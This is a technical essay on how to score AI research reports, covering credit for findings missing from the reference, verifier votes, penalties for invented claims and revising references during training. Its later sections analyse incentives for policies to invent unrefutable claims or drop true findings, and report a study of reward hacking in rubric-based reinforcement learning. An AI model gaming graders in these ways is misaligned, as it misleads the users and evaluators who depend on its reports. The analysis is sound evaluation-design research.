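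Video captions are also easier to check than reports, because the verifier has all the evidence from the start. In research reports, partial credit would probably go to more false claims and miss more true ones.

### Rechecking unmatched claims by vote

Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, give full credit to an unmatched claim if enough models accept it. Their benchmark has 100 data tables from business settings, each with a goal and ten reference insights. An agent analyses the table and writes its own insights. A grading model scores each against the reference insights, and an insight whose best score is above 5 counts as correct. Three language models then recheck the others, and an insight passes if at least two judge it correct. The score is

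novelty = (M + C) / (M + N)

where M is the number of insights that match the reference, N is the number that don't, and C is how many of those N pass the vote.

This score is verified precision with a vote as the verifier, except that nobody rechecks the matched insights. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how much an agent discovers. A would score 1.00 with no extra findings, and B would score 0.92 with five. On tables about assets and users, the best agent, Agent Poirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.875 both before and after the vote, so the vote accepted nothing new. On tables about strategy and goals, the vote raised its score from 0.542 to 0.646, still well below 0.875. Reporting C separately for each report would give more information about discovery.

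Overall, that agent scored 76.2%, the highest result. Averaged over the eight business categories, the vote raised its score from 0.734 to 0.775, so the models accepted roughly 15% of its unmatched insights. The largest relative gain was 13.3%, for an agent based on DeepSeek-V3. Most of the unmatched insights may have been wrong or irrelevant, or the vote may have rejected many good ones. Zhu and colleagues report no human check of the votes, so we can't tell.

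The voters may not be able to check the claims they vote on. They receive the goal, a summary of the table's columns and earlier insights, but the description mentions no access to the table's rows. In one example, the agent reports that one IT manager oversees staff in 23 locations and the other in 12. This insight matches nothing in the reference, so it would go to the vote. Confirming the two numbers requires counting rows, so voters without access to them can judge only whether the claim sounds plausible. A verifier could check the numbers by running a short query on the table.

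Repetition is another problem. In the same example, seven of the agent's twelve insights say that one manager supervises about three times as many people as the other. All seven count as matched, as do two others, so the score before the vote is 9/12, or 0.75. If the scorer merged the repetitions first, the score would be 3/6, or 0.50.

Matched insights can also be wrong. For a table of 500 incidents, the reference insights include one that an employee named David Loo reported far more incidents than anyone else and another that every caller reported 125. They can't both be true, but an agent that repeats either one gets credit without a recheck.

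A vote adds most when the voters make different mistakes. If three models each accept 20% of false claims independently, the chance that at least two of them accept a given false claim is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.10

If the three models always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 0.20 and the second and third models add nothing. In real panels, the models' errors are partly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. At that level, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5. By the same formula, three judges provide about as much as 2.1 independent ones.

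Other panels have done worse. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and didn't meaningfully outperform the best single judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was correct on 98.4%.

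Choosing stronger voters may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer. This is a particular concern for extra findings, because all three voters may reject a surprising but correct result or accept a plausible invention. Giving the voters different evidence would probably reduce shared errors more than adding models that read the same text. For example, one voter could run a query, another could search the literature and a third could read the cited page.

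### A penalty that makes invention unprofitable

A bonus for extra findings also pays for any inventions that the verifier accepts, but a penalty for rejected claims can remove the profit. Let b be the bonus for an accepted extra claim and c the cost of a rejected one. If the verifier accepts 20% of false claims, an invented claim earns on average

0.2b − 0.8c

This is negative only if c is greater than b/4. With a bonus of half a point, the penalty for a rejected claim must be more than 0.125 points. If q is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, the general condition is c > bq/(1 − q).

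A cap limits how much a policy can earn by inventing claims, but a policy below the cap still gains by trying. If each accepted claim earns half a point and the bonus is capped at two points, a policy needs four accepted claims to collect the full bonus. It can get them by inventing about 20 claims, of which the verifier accepts 4 on average. A penalty of b/4 for each of the 16 rejected claims would subtract two points and cancel the gain.

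Combining the cap with the penalty gives a policy a reason to withhold real findings. Once it reaches the cap, another extra claim cannot raise its score but may lower it, so a policy with ten real findings might report only four or five. If the penalty works, the designer can set a higher cap.

The penalty also falls on true claims that the verifier wrongly rejects. If it accepts 90% of true claims, a true extra claim earns 0.9b on average without a penalty, and with a penalty of b/4 it earns

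0.9b − 0.1 × b/4 = 0.875b

With a bonus of half a point, the expected total for B's five extra findings, before any cap, falls from 2.25 to 2.19 points. The average loss is small, but each wrongly rejected finding lowers its report's score by 0.125 points compared with leaving that finding out.

The loss is much greater for findings that are hard to confirm. At a penalty of b/4, including a true claim raises the expected score only if its chance of acceptance is above 20%. Suppose the verifier can confirm only 15% of a policy's most original findings and rejects the rest. Each would then change the score by 0.15b − 0.85 × b/4 ≈ −0.06b on average, and the policy would learn to omit them.

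Giving no bonus and no penalty when the verifier can't decide helps with this. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of false claims, rejects 40% and can't decide on the other 40%. The penalty then has to exceed b/2, because fewer false claims incur it. But if the verifier accepts 15% of the original findings, rejects only 5% and can't decide on the other 80%, each finding now earns 0.15b − 0.05 × b/2 = 0.125b on average with a penalty of about b/2.

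This creates a new loophole, because a policy can invent claims that are hard to refute. If the verifier accepts 10% of these inventions and can't determine the rest, they raise the expected score however large the penalty for rejection is. Deducting just over b/9 for every undetermined claim would make them lower the expected score instead, and the original findings would still earn about 0.04b each. That margin is thin, and it depends on acceptance rates, which a designer has to measure separately for hard-to-check claims.

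A penalty of b/4 also only deters claims that the policy knows to be false. More often, a policy is unsure. If a claim has a 10% chance of being true, the verifier accepts it with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and including it earns 0.27b − 0.73 × b/4, or about 0.09b. To discourage weak guesses, the penalty has to be considerably higher. With the same verifier, which accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and no undetermined claims:

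| Include a claim only if its chance of being true is above | Penalty for a rejected claim | Average credit for a true claim | Average credit for a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25b | 0.88b | 0 |
| 50% | 1.22b | 0.78b | −0.78b |
| 80% | 3.17b | 0.58b | −2.33b |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a similar rule for tests in which a model may answer "I don't know". The instructions state a confidence target, which determines the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. These penalties assume a grader that makes no mistakes. In the table, a target of 50% requires a penalty of 1.22b rather than b because the verifier accepts some false claims and rejects some true ones.

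*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty produces a policy with one fixed confidence threshold. The method TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. Anyone who trains a report writer this way must therefore choose in advance how certain it should be before it includes a claim. A medical report might need a threshold of 80%, while a list of research leads could be useful at 50% or lower, particularly if it includes the uncertainty of each lead.

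The designer should recalculate the penalty whenever they retest the verifier during training. If its acceptance rate for false claims has risen from 20% to 50%, the break-even penalty has risen from b/4 to b.

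## Adding accepted findings to the reference

Adding an extra finding to the reference affects the score of every report on the question, whereas a bonus affects only the report that contains the finding. For example, adding B's five extra findings lowered A's score. But once a finding is in the reference, later reports can earn credit for it through ordinary matching, and nobody has to verify it again.

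A designer can either expand the reference before scoring begins, by doing more thorough research on the question than goes into a single report, or revise it as new reports arrive.

### Wider research before scoring

Most rubric writers start with a question and ask a model what a good answer should contain. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, work in the opposite order. They research a topic first, then write a question and criteria to fit the evidence:

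1. A model takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, turns it into a broad question and retrieves documents.
2. It proposes narrower sub-questions, retrieves documents for each, and keeps only the sub-questions that the documents can answer.
3. It divides these further, down to a depth of three. The result is an evidence tree with about 55 questions on average.
4. Working upwards from the narrowest questions, it writes one research question and a list of criteria for a good report.
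5. Another model compares the criteria with the evidence and the question, then keeps, revises or drops the pair.

The last step does a lot of work. The checking model revised 91.5% of the 9,838 candidates and dropped 7.9%.

To test whether the trees help, Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 75 steps on the same questions, changing only the criteria. Its average over three benchmarks was 67.1 with the full method, 65.6 without the revision step, 64.8 with criteria written from the question alone, and 63.3 with criteria written after a single search. The comparison probably favours the trees, because a model wrote the questions to fit them. A real user's question comes without a tree, and a tree built afterwards may fit it less well.

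They also took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. The original scored higher than the corrupted copy in 93.9% of pairs with the tree-based criteria and in 86.8% with criteria based on a search. Some of this lead may come from the choice of reports, because the model that wrote them had been trained on tree-based criteria and was therefore more likely to mention the facts that such criteria cover.

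Even with this much research, the final reference has only 7 criteria on average, which draw on just 5 of the tree's narrowest questions. The model may discard the rest as peripheral or redundant, and a report that answers one of the discarded questions gets no credit for it. A designer could keep the discarded branches so that the verifier already has documents to start from when an extra claim matches one of them.

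*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* starts with the question and has an agent search over several rounds, using earlier results to choose later searches. The agent collects facts, requirements and common mistakes, which a model turns into yes-or-no criteria. With GPT-5 doing this work, the rubrics averaged 24.4 criteria, compared with 8.9 for rubrics that came with existing benchmarks.

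The longer rubrics made little difference. A model trained on them scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench, while one trained on the benchmarks' own rubrics scored 73.2 and 42.6. Training on rubrics written by Gemini gave lower scores, 71.7 and 41.5. A separate test of rubric size gave mixed results. The largest rubrics, with 40 to 50 criteria, produced the best average on research tasks at 50.6, followed by the smallest at 48.7 and the medium ones at 45.4.

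Wider research reduces the number of extra findings but doesn't eliminate them, because even the best agents miss some necessary searches. The policy may also become better at research than the agent that wrote the criteria. If the reference stays fixed during training, the policy gets no credit for correct findings that the reference lacks.

### Criteria that change during training

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, revise the criteria while the policy learns. DR Tulu is an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 9,000 questions. For each question, the procedure is:

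1. Before training, a search retrieves documents on the question, and GPT-4.1 writes starting criteria from them. These stay in use throughout. (About 4,000 questions start with the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues instead.)
2. When the question comes up in training, the policy searches and writes a group of reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria. It then writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or relevant new knowledge that the existing criteria lack. Negative ones penalize faults, such as copying a source word for word to improve the citation score.
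4. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, old and new. The policy learns from the weighted totals.
5. The procedure removes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the other additions by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

New criteria apply to the same reports that prompted them, so an extra finding can earn credit immediately. Suppose the policy writes eight reports that each meet 6 of 10 equally weighted criteria. All eight score 0.60, so GRPO does not favour any of them. If one also contains an extra finding, and GPT-4.1 adds it as an eleventh criterion, that report scores 7/11, or 0.64, and the others score 6/11, or 0.55. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives +2.65 for the report with the finding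 and −0.38 for each of the others, so the update favours a finding that the original criteria did not include.

The credit may not last beyond this one update, however. If a share p of the reports meets a criterion and the rest don't, the standard deviation of its scores is √(p(1 − p)):

| Reports that meet the criterion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 of 8 | 0.33 |
| 2 or 6 of 8 | 0.43 |
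| 3 or 5 of 8 | 0.48 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 |

A finding in only one report therefore ranks below a criterion that half the reports meet. The procedure removes the rare finding if enough of the other additions apply to between two and six reports, but it can also do so when there is room. If each new report has a one-in-eight chance of containing the finding when the question next comes up, the probability that none of the eight does is (7/8)⁸, or 34%. If none does, the standard deviation is zero and the procedure removes the criterion. GPT-4.1 can write it again if a later report contains the finding, but it may not.

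Losing a criterion early matters because each question comes up only a few times. Zhu and colleagues put the number of reports in DR Tulu's training at 486,400, or about 54 per question. In groups of eight, each question would come up about seven times.

Ranking by spread is a sensible way to limit judging, since a criterion that all reports meet or all miss can't affect the current update. But spread measures how well a criterion separates the current reports, not a finding's value to a reader. A designer who wants to reward discovery should keep verified, useful findings on a separate list that is exempt from this pruning. On most visits these findings will add a few judgements and change nothing, but when a report contains one of them again, it will get credit.

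### What the DR Tulu experiments show

Shao and colleagues tested three kinds of fixed criteria by training the same starting model with each for 500 steps. Before this training, the model averaged 54.7 over four benchmarks. Criteria written after a search raised the average to 56.7, and criteria written from the question alone raised it to 55.6. One general prompt for all questions left it almost unchanged at 54.8.

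Nearly all the improvement came from one benchmark, SQAv2, which covers scientific literature and also scores citations. With search-based criteria, the SQAv2 score rose from 73.4 to 82.8. The HealthBench score rose 0.4 points, DeepResearch Bench fell 0.1 and ResearchQA fell 1.7. These runs used only science questions, which may explain the pattern.

In the DeepRubric experiment, by contrast, criteria written after a search did worse than those written from the question alone. The differences are only 1.1 points in one study and 1.5 in the other, so chance may explain part of the conflict. Poor search results could also matter, since the model may write criteria about whatever it found. A designer shouldn't assume that adding one search improves a rubric.

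Shao and colleagues also compared evolving criteria with the starting criteria alone. Without the additions, the average over three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew during training. They attribute this to new knowledge that the policy discovers. They may be right, but the comparison also removed the negative criteria, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from crediting new findings.

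The negative criteria seem to have an effect. In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on one request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. Some of the surveys unexpectedly contained Python code. Evolving criteria began to penalize the code, and it became less common. A run with one fixed criterion had no such correction.

Many of the added criteria are also not about findings. Shao and colleagues used a model with web search to classify them, and it classified 52% as stating specific content that a report should contain. The others were more general, like the prompt's example, which rewards a response for dealing with exceptions to its main solution. To isolate the value of new knowledge, a designer could compare the full method with a version that omits only the positive criteria stating a specific finding. If that version did just as well, the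 improvement would have to come from the negative and general criteria.

OnlineRubrics, a 2025 method by Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, also writes new criteria during training, by comparing pairs of responses. According to Shao and colleagues, the model that writes the criteria has no outside sources. It can detect that one response contains a claim the other lacks, but it can check that claim only against its own knowledge. Shao and colleagues argue that this mostly reshapes the policy's existing knowledge and adds little new knowledge. The concern is plausible for recent findings, though a model without sources can still detect faults such as repetition or a missing part of the answer.

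### Findings that contradict the reference

A new finding can't simply join the reference if it contradicts an item already there. Audit-then-Score, a protocol that Huang and colleagues developed for their benchmark of claims from research reports, settles such conflicts before anyone calculates a score:

1. A verifier, called the challenger, judges each claim in the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the current verdict, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
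3. An auditor compares these with the reasons recorded for the current verdict, and accepts the challenge if its case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes create a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger's score comes from that version.

A designer can apply the same steps to a reference report. If a report contradicts an item in the reference, the report's source becomes the challenge, and the auditor weighs it against the item's source. This works only if the reference records a source and a reason for every item. The audit also has to come before scoring, because otherwise a report would lose credit for correcting the reference.

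Huang and colleagues tested the protocol with the PhD students who had first judged the claims alone. In three further rounds, the students audited the verdicts of increasingly capable agents. Accuracy here means the share of hidden test claims with the right verdict:

| Round | Agent that the experts audited | Accuracy | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
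| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The audits took about a third of the experts' time and removed most of the errors. The experts didn't just copy the agents. In figures that match the first audit, experts switched to the correct verdict in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept the correct verdict in 83% of the cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong.

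The rise to 90.9% may overstate how well experts audit ordinary claims, because most of the hidden claims were planted errors. The experts also returned to the same claims in every round, so a second look might have helped even without an agent.

Errors that nobody disputes are a more serious problem for a reference. In the same figures, the expert and the agent were both wrong on 11.2% of the claims, and the audit corrected none of these errors. An agent that shares the reference's mistakes will rarely challenge them, so the designer should also audit a random sample of undisputed items.

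Auditing only some of the disputes can save work. Huang and colleagues simulated auditing random shares of the disputes, and accuracy after the third audit was 89.5% with three-quarters of them audited, 85.3% with half and 76.2% with a quarter. They also tried requiring both a person and an agent to approve each change, which raised accuracy in the second audit from 86% to 88% but lowered it in the third from 90.9% to 90.2%. For a reference report, it seems sensible to audit disputes over the highest-weighted items first.

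### References that go out of date

Some items are correct when the designer writes them but become wrong later. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how outdated information affects scorers' ratings. In their scorer, an agent searches for current facts about the question and turns them into yes-or-no criteria. For a question about TikTok's legal status in the United States, one criterion is whether the report gives 23 January 2026 as the current deadline for ByteDance to sell its US operations. RACE's criterion for the same question is only whether the report gives the deadline and explains the conditions for extending it.

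Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly. For each, they produced one report with information up to December 2025 and two that simulated knowledge cutoffs of January 2025 and January 2024. DREAM's coverage score was 79.35 for the current reports, 44.80 for those with the January 2025 cutoff and 22.34 for those with the January 2024 cutoff. RACE's comprehensiveness score was almost the same for the current reports (50.02) and those with the January 2025 cutoff (50.04). The outdated reports met RACE's criteria because an out-of-date deadline satisfies them as well as a current one does.

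But a criterion with a specific date can become outdated. If the government extended the deadline, DREAM's criterion would fail a report that gave the new date and pass one that repeated the old date. The test couldn't reveal this because none of its reports was newer than the criteria. DREAM can avoid the problem by researching its criteria again for each evaluation, but a designer who reuses saved criteria a year later will penalize reports that contain new information.

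*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) keeps its questions current by another method. Where one of its 100 tasks needs a date, the text contains a placeholder that the scorer replaces with the date of the evaluation. One task, for example, is to give a history of artistic styles up to the present. The checklists mostly avoid specific answers. For a question about the US market for enterprise AI services, one item is whether the report provides the market size for 2024 and 2025.

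A checklist item that doesn't specify a figure stays valid longer than one that does, but any figure satisfies it, including a false one. It also can't be used to credit an extra finding, such as a revised estimate that corrects the usual number. A checklist of such items needs a separate fact check, which LiveResearchBench partly provides by checking citations.

A reference can combine the advantages of both by storing the lasting question separately from the dated answer:

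| Part of the item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the current deadline for ByteDance to sell its US operations? |
| Answer | 23 January 2026 |
| Last checked | 20 December 2025 |
| Check again by | 23 January 2026 |
| Source | The order that sets the deadline |

When the review date passes, a verifier looks for a newer answer before the item counts again. A report that gives a different answer based on a newer source can also trigger this check early. Facts that don't change, such as the result of a completed trial, can have a distant review date, although later research may change how to interpret them.

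### Comparing scores across versions

Adding a finding to the reference lowers the recall of reports that lack it, so scores from different versions of the reference aren't comparable. On a chart of training progress, the drop after a revision could look like a sudden loss of ability.

The designer should number each version of the reference, publish that number with every score, and compare only scores from the same version. During training, the designer can revise the reference between updates, because GRPO compares reports within one group, but all reports in a group must be scored against the same version. To track progress over time, the designer also needs a separate set of questions whose references do not change during the run.

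The version number should also cover the judge and the search tools. On ResearchQA, Shao and colleagues report 75.7 for their final model. Zhu and colleagues list a 1,900-step version of it at 74.3, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* reports 67.1 for a model labelled DR-Tulu-RL-8B, tested with a simulated search engine. Differences in set-up may therefore change scores by more than the few points that often separate competing methods.

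Older reports need new scores after the reference is revised. If the designer has stored the reports and the judge's decision on each item, the judge only has to assess the new and changed items. Adding 5 items to a reference of 10 takes 1,000 new judgements for 200 reports, compared with 3,000 for a complete rescore. Removing an item requires no new judgements, because the scorer can recalculate recall from the stored decisions.

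A report from 2025 shouldn't lose credit for omitting a study from 2026. When rescoring an old report, the scorer should leave out items whose evidence appeared after the report's date, and use the answers that were correct on that date. To compare an old agent with a new one on current knowledge, the designer has to run the old agent again.

### Keeping false claims out

If the verifier accepts a false claim, the report containing it gets undeserved credit, but adding the claim to the reference affects the score of every later report. Suppose a reference has 14 true items and 1 false one. A report with all the true items scores 14/15, or 0.93, and must repeat the false one to reach 1.00. A policy trained on this reference would learn to state the false claim.

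If 25% of the accepted claims are false, as in the earlier example of a policy that guesses often, adding 20 accepted claims at once would put about five false ones into the reference.

Checking that a cited source supports a finding does little to keep false findings out of the reference. Ben Avraham and colleagues prepared true and false versions of 15 claims, each version with a citation that supported it. For example, a false claim about how much of the brain people use cited a website that makes the same claim. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, DeepResearch Bench's citation score didn't change, but DREAM's factuality score, which comes from an independent search for evidence, fell steadily.

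The accuracy of automatically written criteria is also less certain than reported scores can suggest. Shao and colleagues report a factuality of 1.00 for DR Tulu's evolving criteria, compared with 0.97 for the starting criteria and 0.94 for those written without a search. However, they instructed the checker not to lower the score for a claim that lacks evidence unless there is evidence against it. A perfect score therefore means that the checker found no errors, but it may not have confirmed every criterion. New findings are the most likely to lack confirmation.

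Adding a claim to the reference should therefore require more checking than crediting it in a single report does. A claim could receive its bonus after one check, but be added to the reference only after a literature check and approval by a second verifier that uses different evidence. For the items with the highest weights, the second verifier should be a specialist.

The designer can also admit a finding in two stages. At first it is optional, so a report gains credit for including it but loses nothing by leaving it out. It becomes required if it survives later challenges and a reader would expect any good answer to contain it. Some findings should stay optional permanently. For example, a clever calculation from two obscure tables may deserve credit, but penalizing every other report for not thinking of it would be unreasonable.

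### Who gets to change the reference

A system that submits more challenges will have more influence on the reference, even if its findings are no better. Suppose that agents X and Y each report 25 of a reference's 50 items, and each has 40 extra claims, half of them true and useful. X submits all 40 for review and Y submits 10. If the auditor judges perfectly and the findings don't overlap, X adds 20 items and Y adds 5:

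| Claims reviewed | Items in the new reference | Recall of X | Recall of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25/50 = 0.50 | 25/50 = 0.50 |
| 40 from X, 10 from Y | 75 | 45/75 = 0.60 | 30/75 = 0.40 |
| 10 from each | 60 | 30/60 = 0.50 | 30/60 = 0.50 |

The two agents are equally good, but X leads by 0.20 because it submitted more claims. Scoring each agent without its own additions, as in Zobel's test, doesn't remove the bias. X would then score 25/55, or 0.45, and Y would score 25/70, or 0.36, because the reference used to score Y still includes all 20 of X's additions.

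The designer should choose which claims to review by drawing an equal random sample of extra claims from each system, and should hide from the auditor which system made each claim. Systems can still challenge items as wrong, but each should have the same limit on challenges.

Even a fair procedure can gradually adapt the reference to the habits of the agents and auditors who revise it. Huang and colleagues recognize this risk and plan a new expert audit whenever changes exceed 5% of the benchmark's verdicts. A single change to a 10-item reference is 10%, so a designer should apply such a rule to the whole set of questions. Keeping a few agents that never contribute findings also helps. If their scores fall relative to the contributors' with each revision, specialists should check whether the added items would matter to a reader or just reflect the contributors' habits.

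The risk is greatest when the policy writes its own criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* tests this by having each trained model research and write the rubrics for the next round of training. Two or three rounds worked reasonably well. In a longer run with a 30-billion-parameter model, the average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training failed completely in the fifth.

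The share of rewards at the extremes, either 0 or at least 0.99, fell from 9.6% in the first round to 5.4% in the second, then rose to 19.5% in the third, one round before the collapse. The suggested rule is to stop when this share exceeds both 15% and twice the previous round's value. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but two models are little evidence for an exact threshold.

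Keeping the writer of the criteria separate from the policy is safer. Shao and colleagues did this even when they replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu's training had started. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. This suggests that the writer doesn't have to be much stronger than the policy. In that run, though, Qwen3-8B was given only the final reports, not the search results behind them, so it couldn't check new claims against their sources. A designer who uses a small model to propose criteria still needs a verifier to decide which ones enter the reference.

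## Testing whether a trained model learns that new findings do not pay

When a scorer gives no credit for a finding outside the reference, a single report loses a few points. If this happens repeatedly in training, the policy might learn to stop looking for such findings. Whether it does depends first on the scoring rule.

### One group of four reports

Suppose a policy writes four reports on a question whose reference has 10 findings. A and B are the same reports as before: A has 8 matched claims, and B has 6 matched claims, 5 extra findings and 1 false claim. C contains B's six matched claims and nothing else, and D has 4 matched claims. The number in brackets is the advantage, which is the score after GRPO has adjusted it for the group's average and spread:

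| Report | Recall | F1 with reference precision | Recall plus half a point per extra finding, up to two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (+1.41) | 0.89 (+1.43) | 0.80 (+0.90) |
| B | 0.60 (0) | 0.55 (−1.03) | 0.80 (+0.90) |
| C | 0.60 (0) | 0.75 (+0.44) | 0.60 (−0.30) |
| D | 0.40 (−1.41) | 0.57 (−0.84) | 0.40 (−1.51) |

Under recall, B and C both have an advantage of zero, so the update favours neither, and B's extra work makes no difference. Under F1, B scores below C and D, though D has only four findings, so the update discourages reports like B more than any other in the group. With the bonus, B ties with A, and C falls below average. B would score 0.64 and stay ahead of C even if the scorer deducted 1.6 points for its false claim. That is roughly the penalty needed if the policy should include only claims it is at least 80% sure of.

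Real groups are noisier. An extra finding may appear in a report that scores well for other reasons, and the update will then favour it by accident. The overall effect across many groups depends on whether reports with more extra findings tend to have higher or lower advantages. A designer can measure this during any training run by having a verifier count the extra findings in a sample of groups and correlating the counts with the advantages. In the table, the correlation is zero under recall, negative under F1 and positive under the bonus. A persistently negative correlation would be an early warning, but it wouldn't predict exactly how the policy will change, because an update on one question also affects reports on others.

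### Why the policy may keep looking

There is a good argument that none of this matters much. The policy has no access to the reference, so it can't determine which six of B's 11 true and useful findings will match and search only for those. If all 11 seem equally likely to match, leaving out five at random would lose 2.7 matched findings on average, and recall would fall from 0.60 to 0.33. Looking for important findings may be the best way to match an unseen list of them. Training would then encourage good research, and extra findings would be a by-product.

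This argument explains why a score against an incomplete reference can still train a better researcher, but it assumes that the policy can't tell which findings are likely to match the reference. Over thousands of questions, a policy can learn which kinds of findings tend to appear in references, even if it never sees one. If a model writes the references from survey papers, for example, they will include many established results and few from last month.

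### When a true finding is not worth including

Under F1, we can calculate how often a kind of finding must match to be worth including. If a report has n claims, of which M match different items in a reference of R items, then precision is M/n, recall is M/R, and

F1 = 2M / (n + R)

Add one claim that has a probability p of matching a new item. The expected score becomes 2(M + p)/(n + R + 1), which is higher than before only if

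p > M / (n + R) = F1/2

A policy that maximizes F1 should include a claim only if its chance of matching is more than half the best F1 the policy can achieve. At an F1 of 0.6, the threshold is 0.3. If references contain a certain kind of finding only 10% of the time, the policy should leave it out even if it is always true, because the threshold depends on matching and not on truth. For example, a report with 10 claims and 6 matches against a reference of 10 has an F1 of 0.60. Adding five true findings with a 10% chance each would reduce its expected F1 to 13/25, or 0.52.

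The threshold also rises as the policy improves. The chances below are invented:

| Kind of finding | Chance of a match | Include at F1 = 0.3? | Include at F1 = 0.6? | Include at F1 = 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result of a well-known study | 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost estimate | 35% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failed replication | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| Result from last month | 10% | No | No | No |

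Reporting failed replications raises a weak policy's reward but lowers a better policy's. A designer who checks for lost findings only at the start of training could miss the later incentive to drop them.

Giving more weight to recall lowers the threshold only slightly. For the F-beta score, the threshold is the score divided by 1 + β². With β = 1.25, the value that restored recall in the FORK experiments, a score of 0.6 gives a threshold of 0.23. At the same score, including a kind of finding with a 10% chance would require β above 2.2.

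Recall alone has no such threshold, because any chance of a match is worth taking when searches and length are unlimited. But if a policy has only 20 searches, and looking for cost estimates produces a match 35% of the time while looking for failed replications does so 20% of the time, it will score higher by looking for cost estimates. The same preference therefore develops under recall, but more slowly and only where a limit on searches or length forces a choice.

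A large enough bonus for verified findings removes the incentive to leave out new ones. In the report with an F1 of 0.60, adding a finding with a 10% chance of matching lowers the expected score by 0.019. If a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and the bonus goes only to unmatched ones, the bonus must be at least 0.024 to offset this loss. That is about a third of the 0.067 that a certain match would add.

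All of this describes the best strategy for a policy that knows the probabilities. Training may not find that strategy, particularly for rare kinds of finding that produce a weak and noisy signal.

### Policies that learn what rubrics contain

Policies do seem to learn what kinds of content a rubric is likely to reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, which only the judge saw. In one medical run, GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly accurate judge, supplied the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted the criteria for 500 questions by type and compared how often the model met them before and after training:

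| What the criterion requires | Share of the weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items, such as symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement of fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
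| The absence of something else undesirable | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest increase was in safety disclaimers. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical question, so the model can add it without information about the particular rubric. Specific statements differ from question to question, and they improved by only about a third as much, although they carry half the weight. We would expect this pattern if a policy learns kinds of content, but disclaimers are also easier to write than facts, so the pattern isn't proof.

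With the rubric's criteria in its prompt, the original model earned 0.75 of the available reward on medical questions, compared with 0.25 without them. After training with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, the model reached at most 0.38 without the rubric. Seeing the rubric helps partly because a criterion often states the fact that the answer should contain. But a policy that can't see the rubric could still gain a lot by guessing its contents better.

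The trained models were worse in other respects. Three frontier models compared the original and trained answers on 500 medical questions, once with the rubric and once without it. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 questions. On 304 of these, or 70%, the judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original when they didn't. Without the rubric, they gave these average ratings from 1 to 7:

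| | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 4.91 |
| Trained model | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 3.89 |

In the best run, which used science questions and the more accurate judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model.

The rise in completeness is the most interesting figure for extra findings, and it supports the view that the policy will keep looking for them. The judges didn't know the rubric, so they could credit relevant content outside it. But the rating would also rise if the trained answers covered more of the expected topics, even if they contained no findings outside the rubric. The models also wrote short answers without searching, and each configuration had only one training run.

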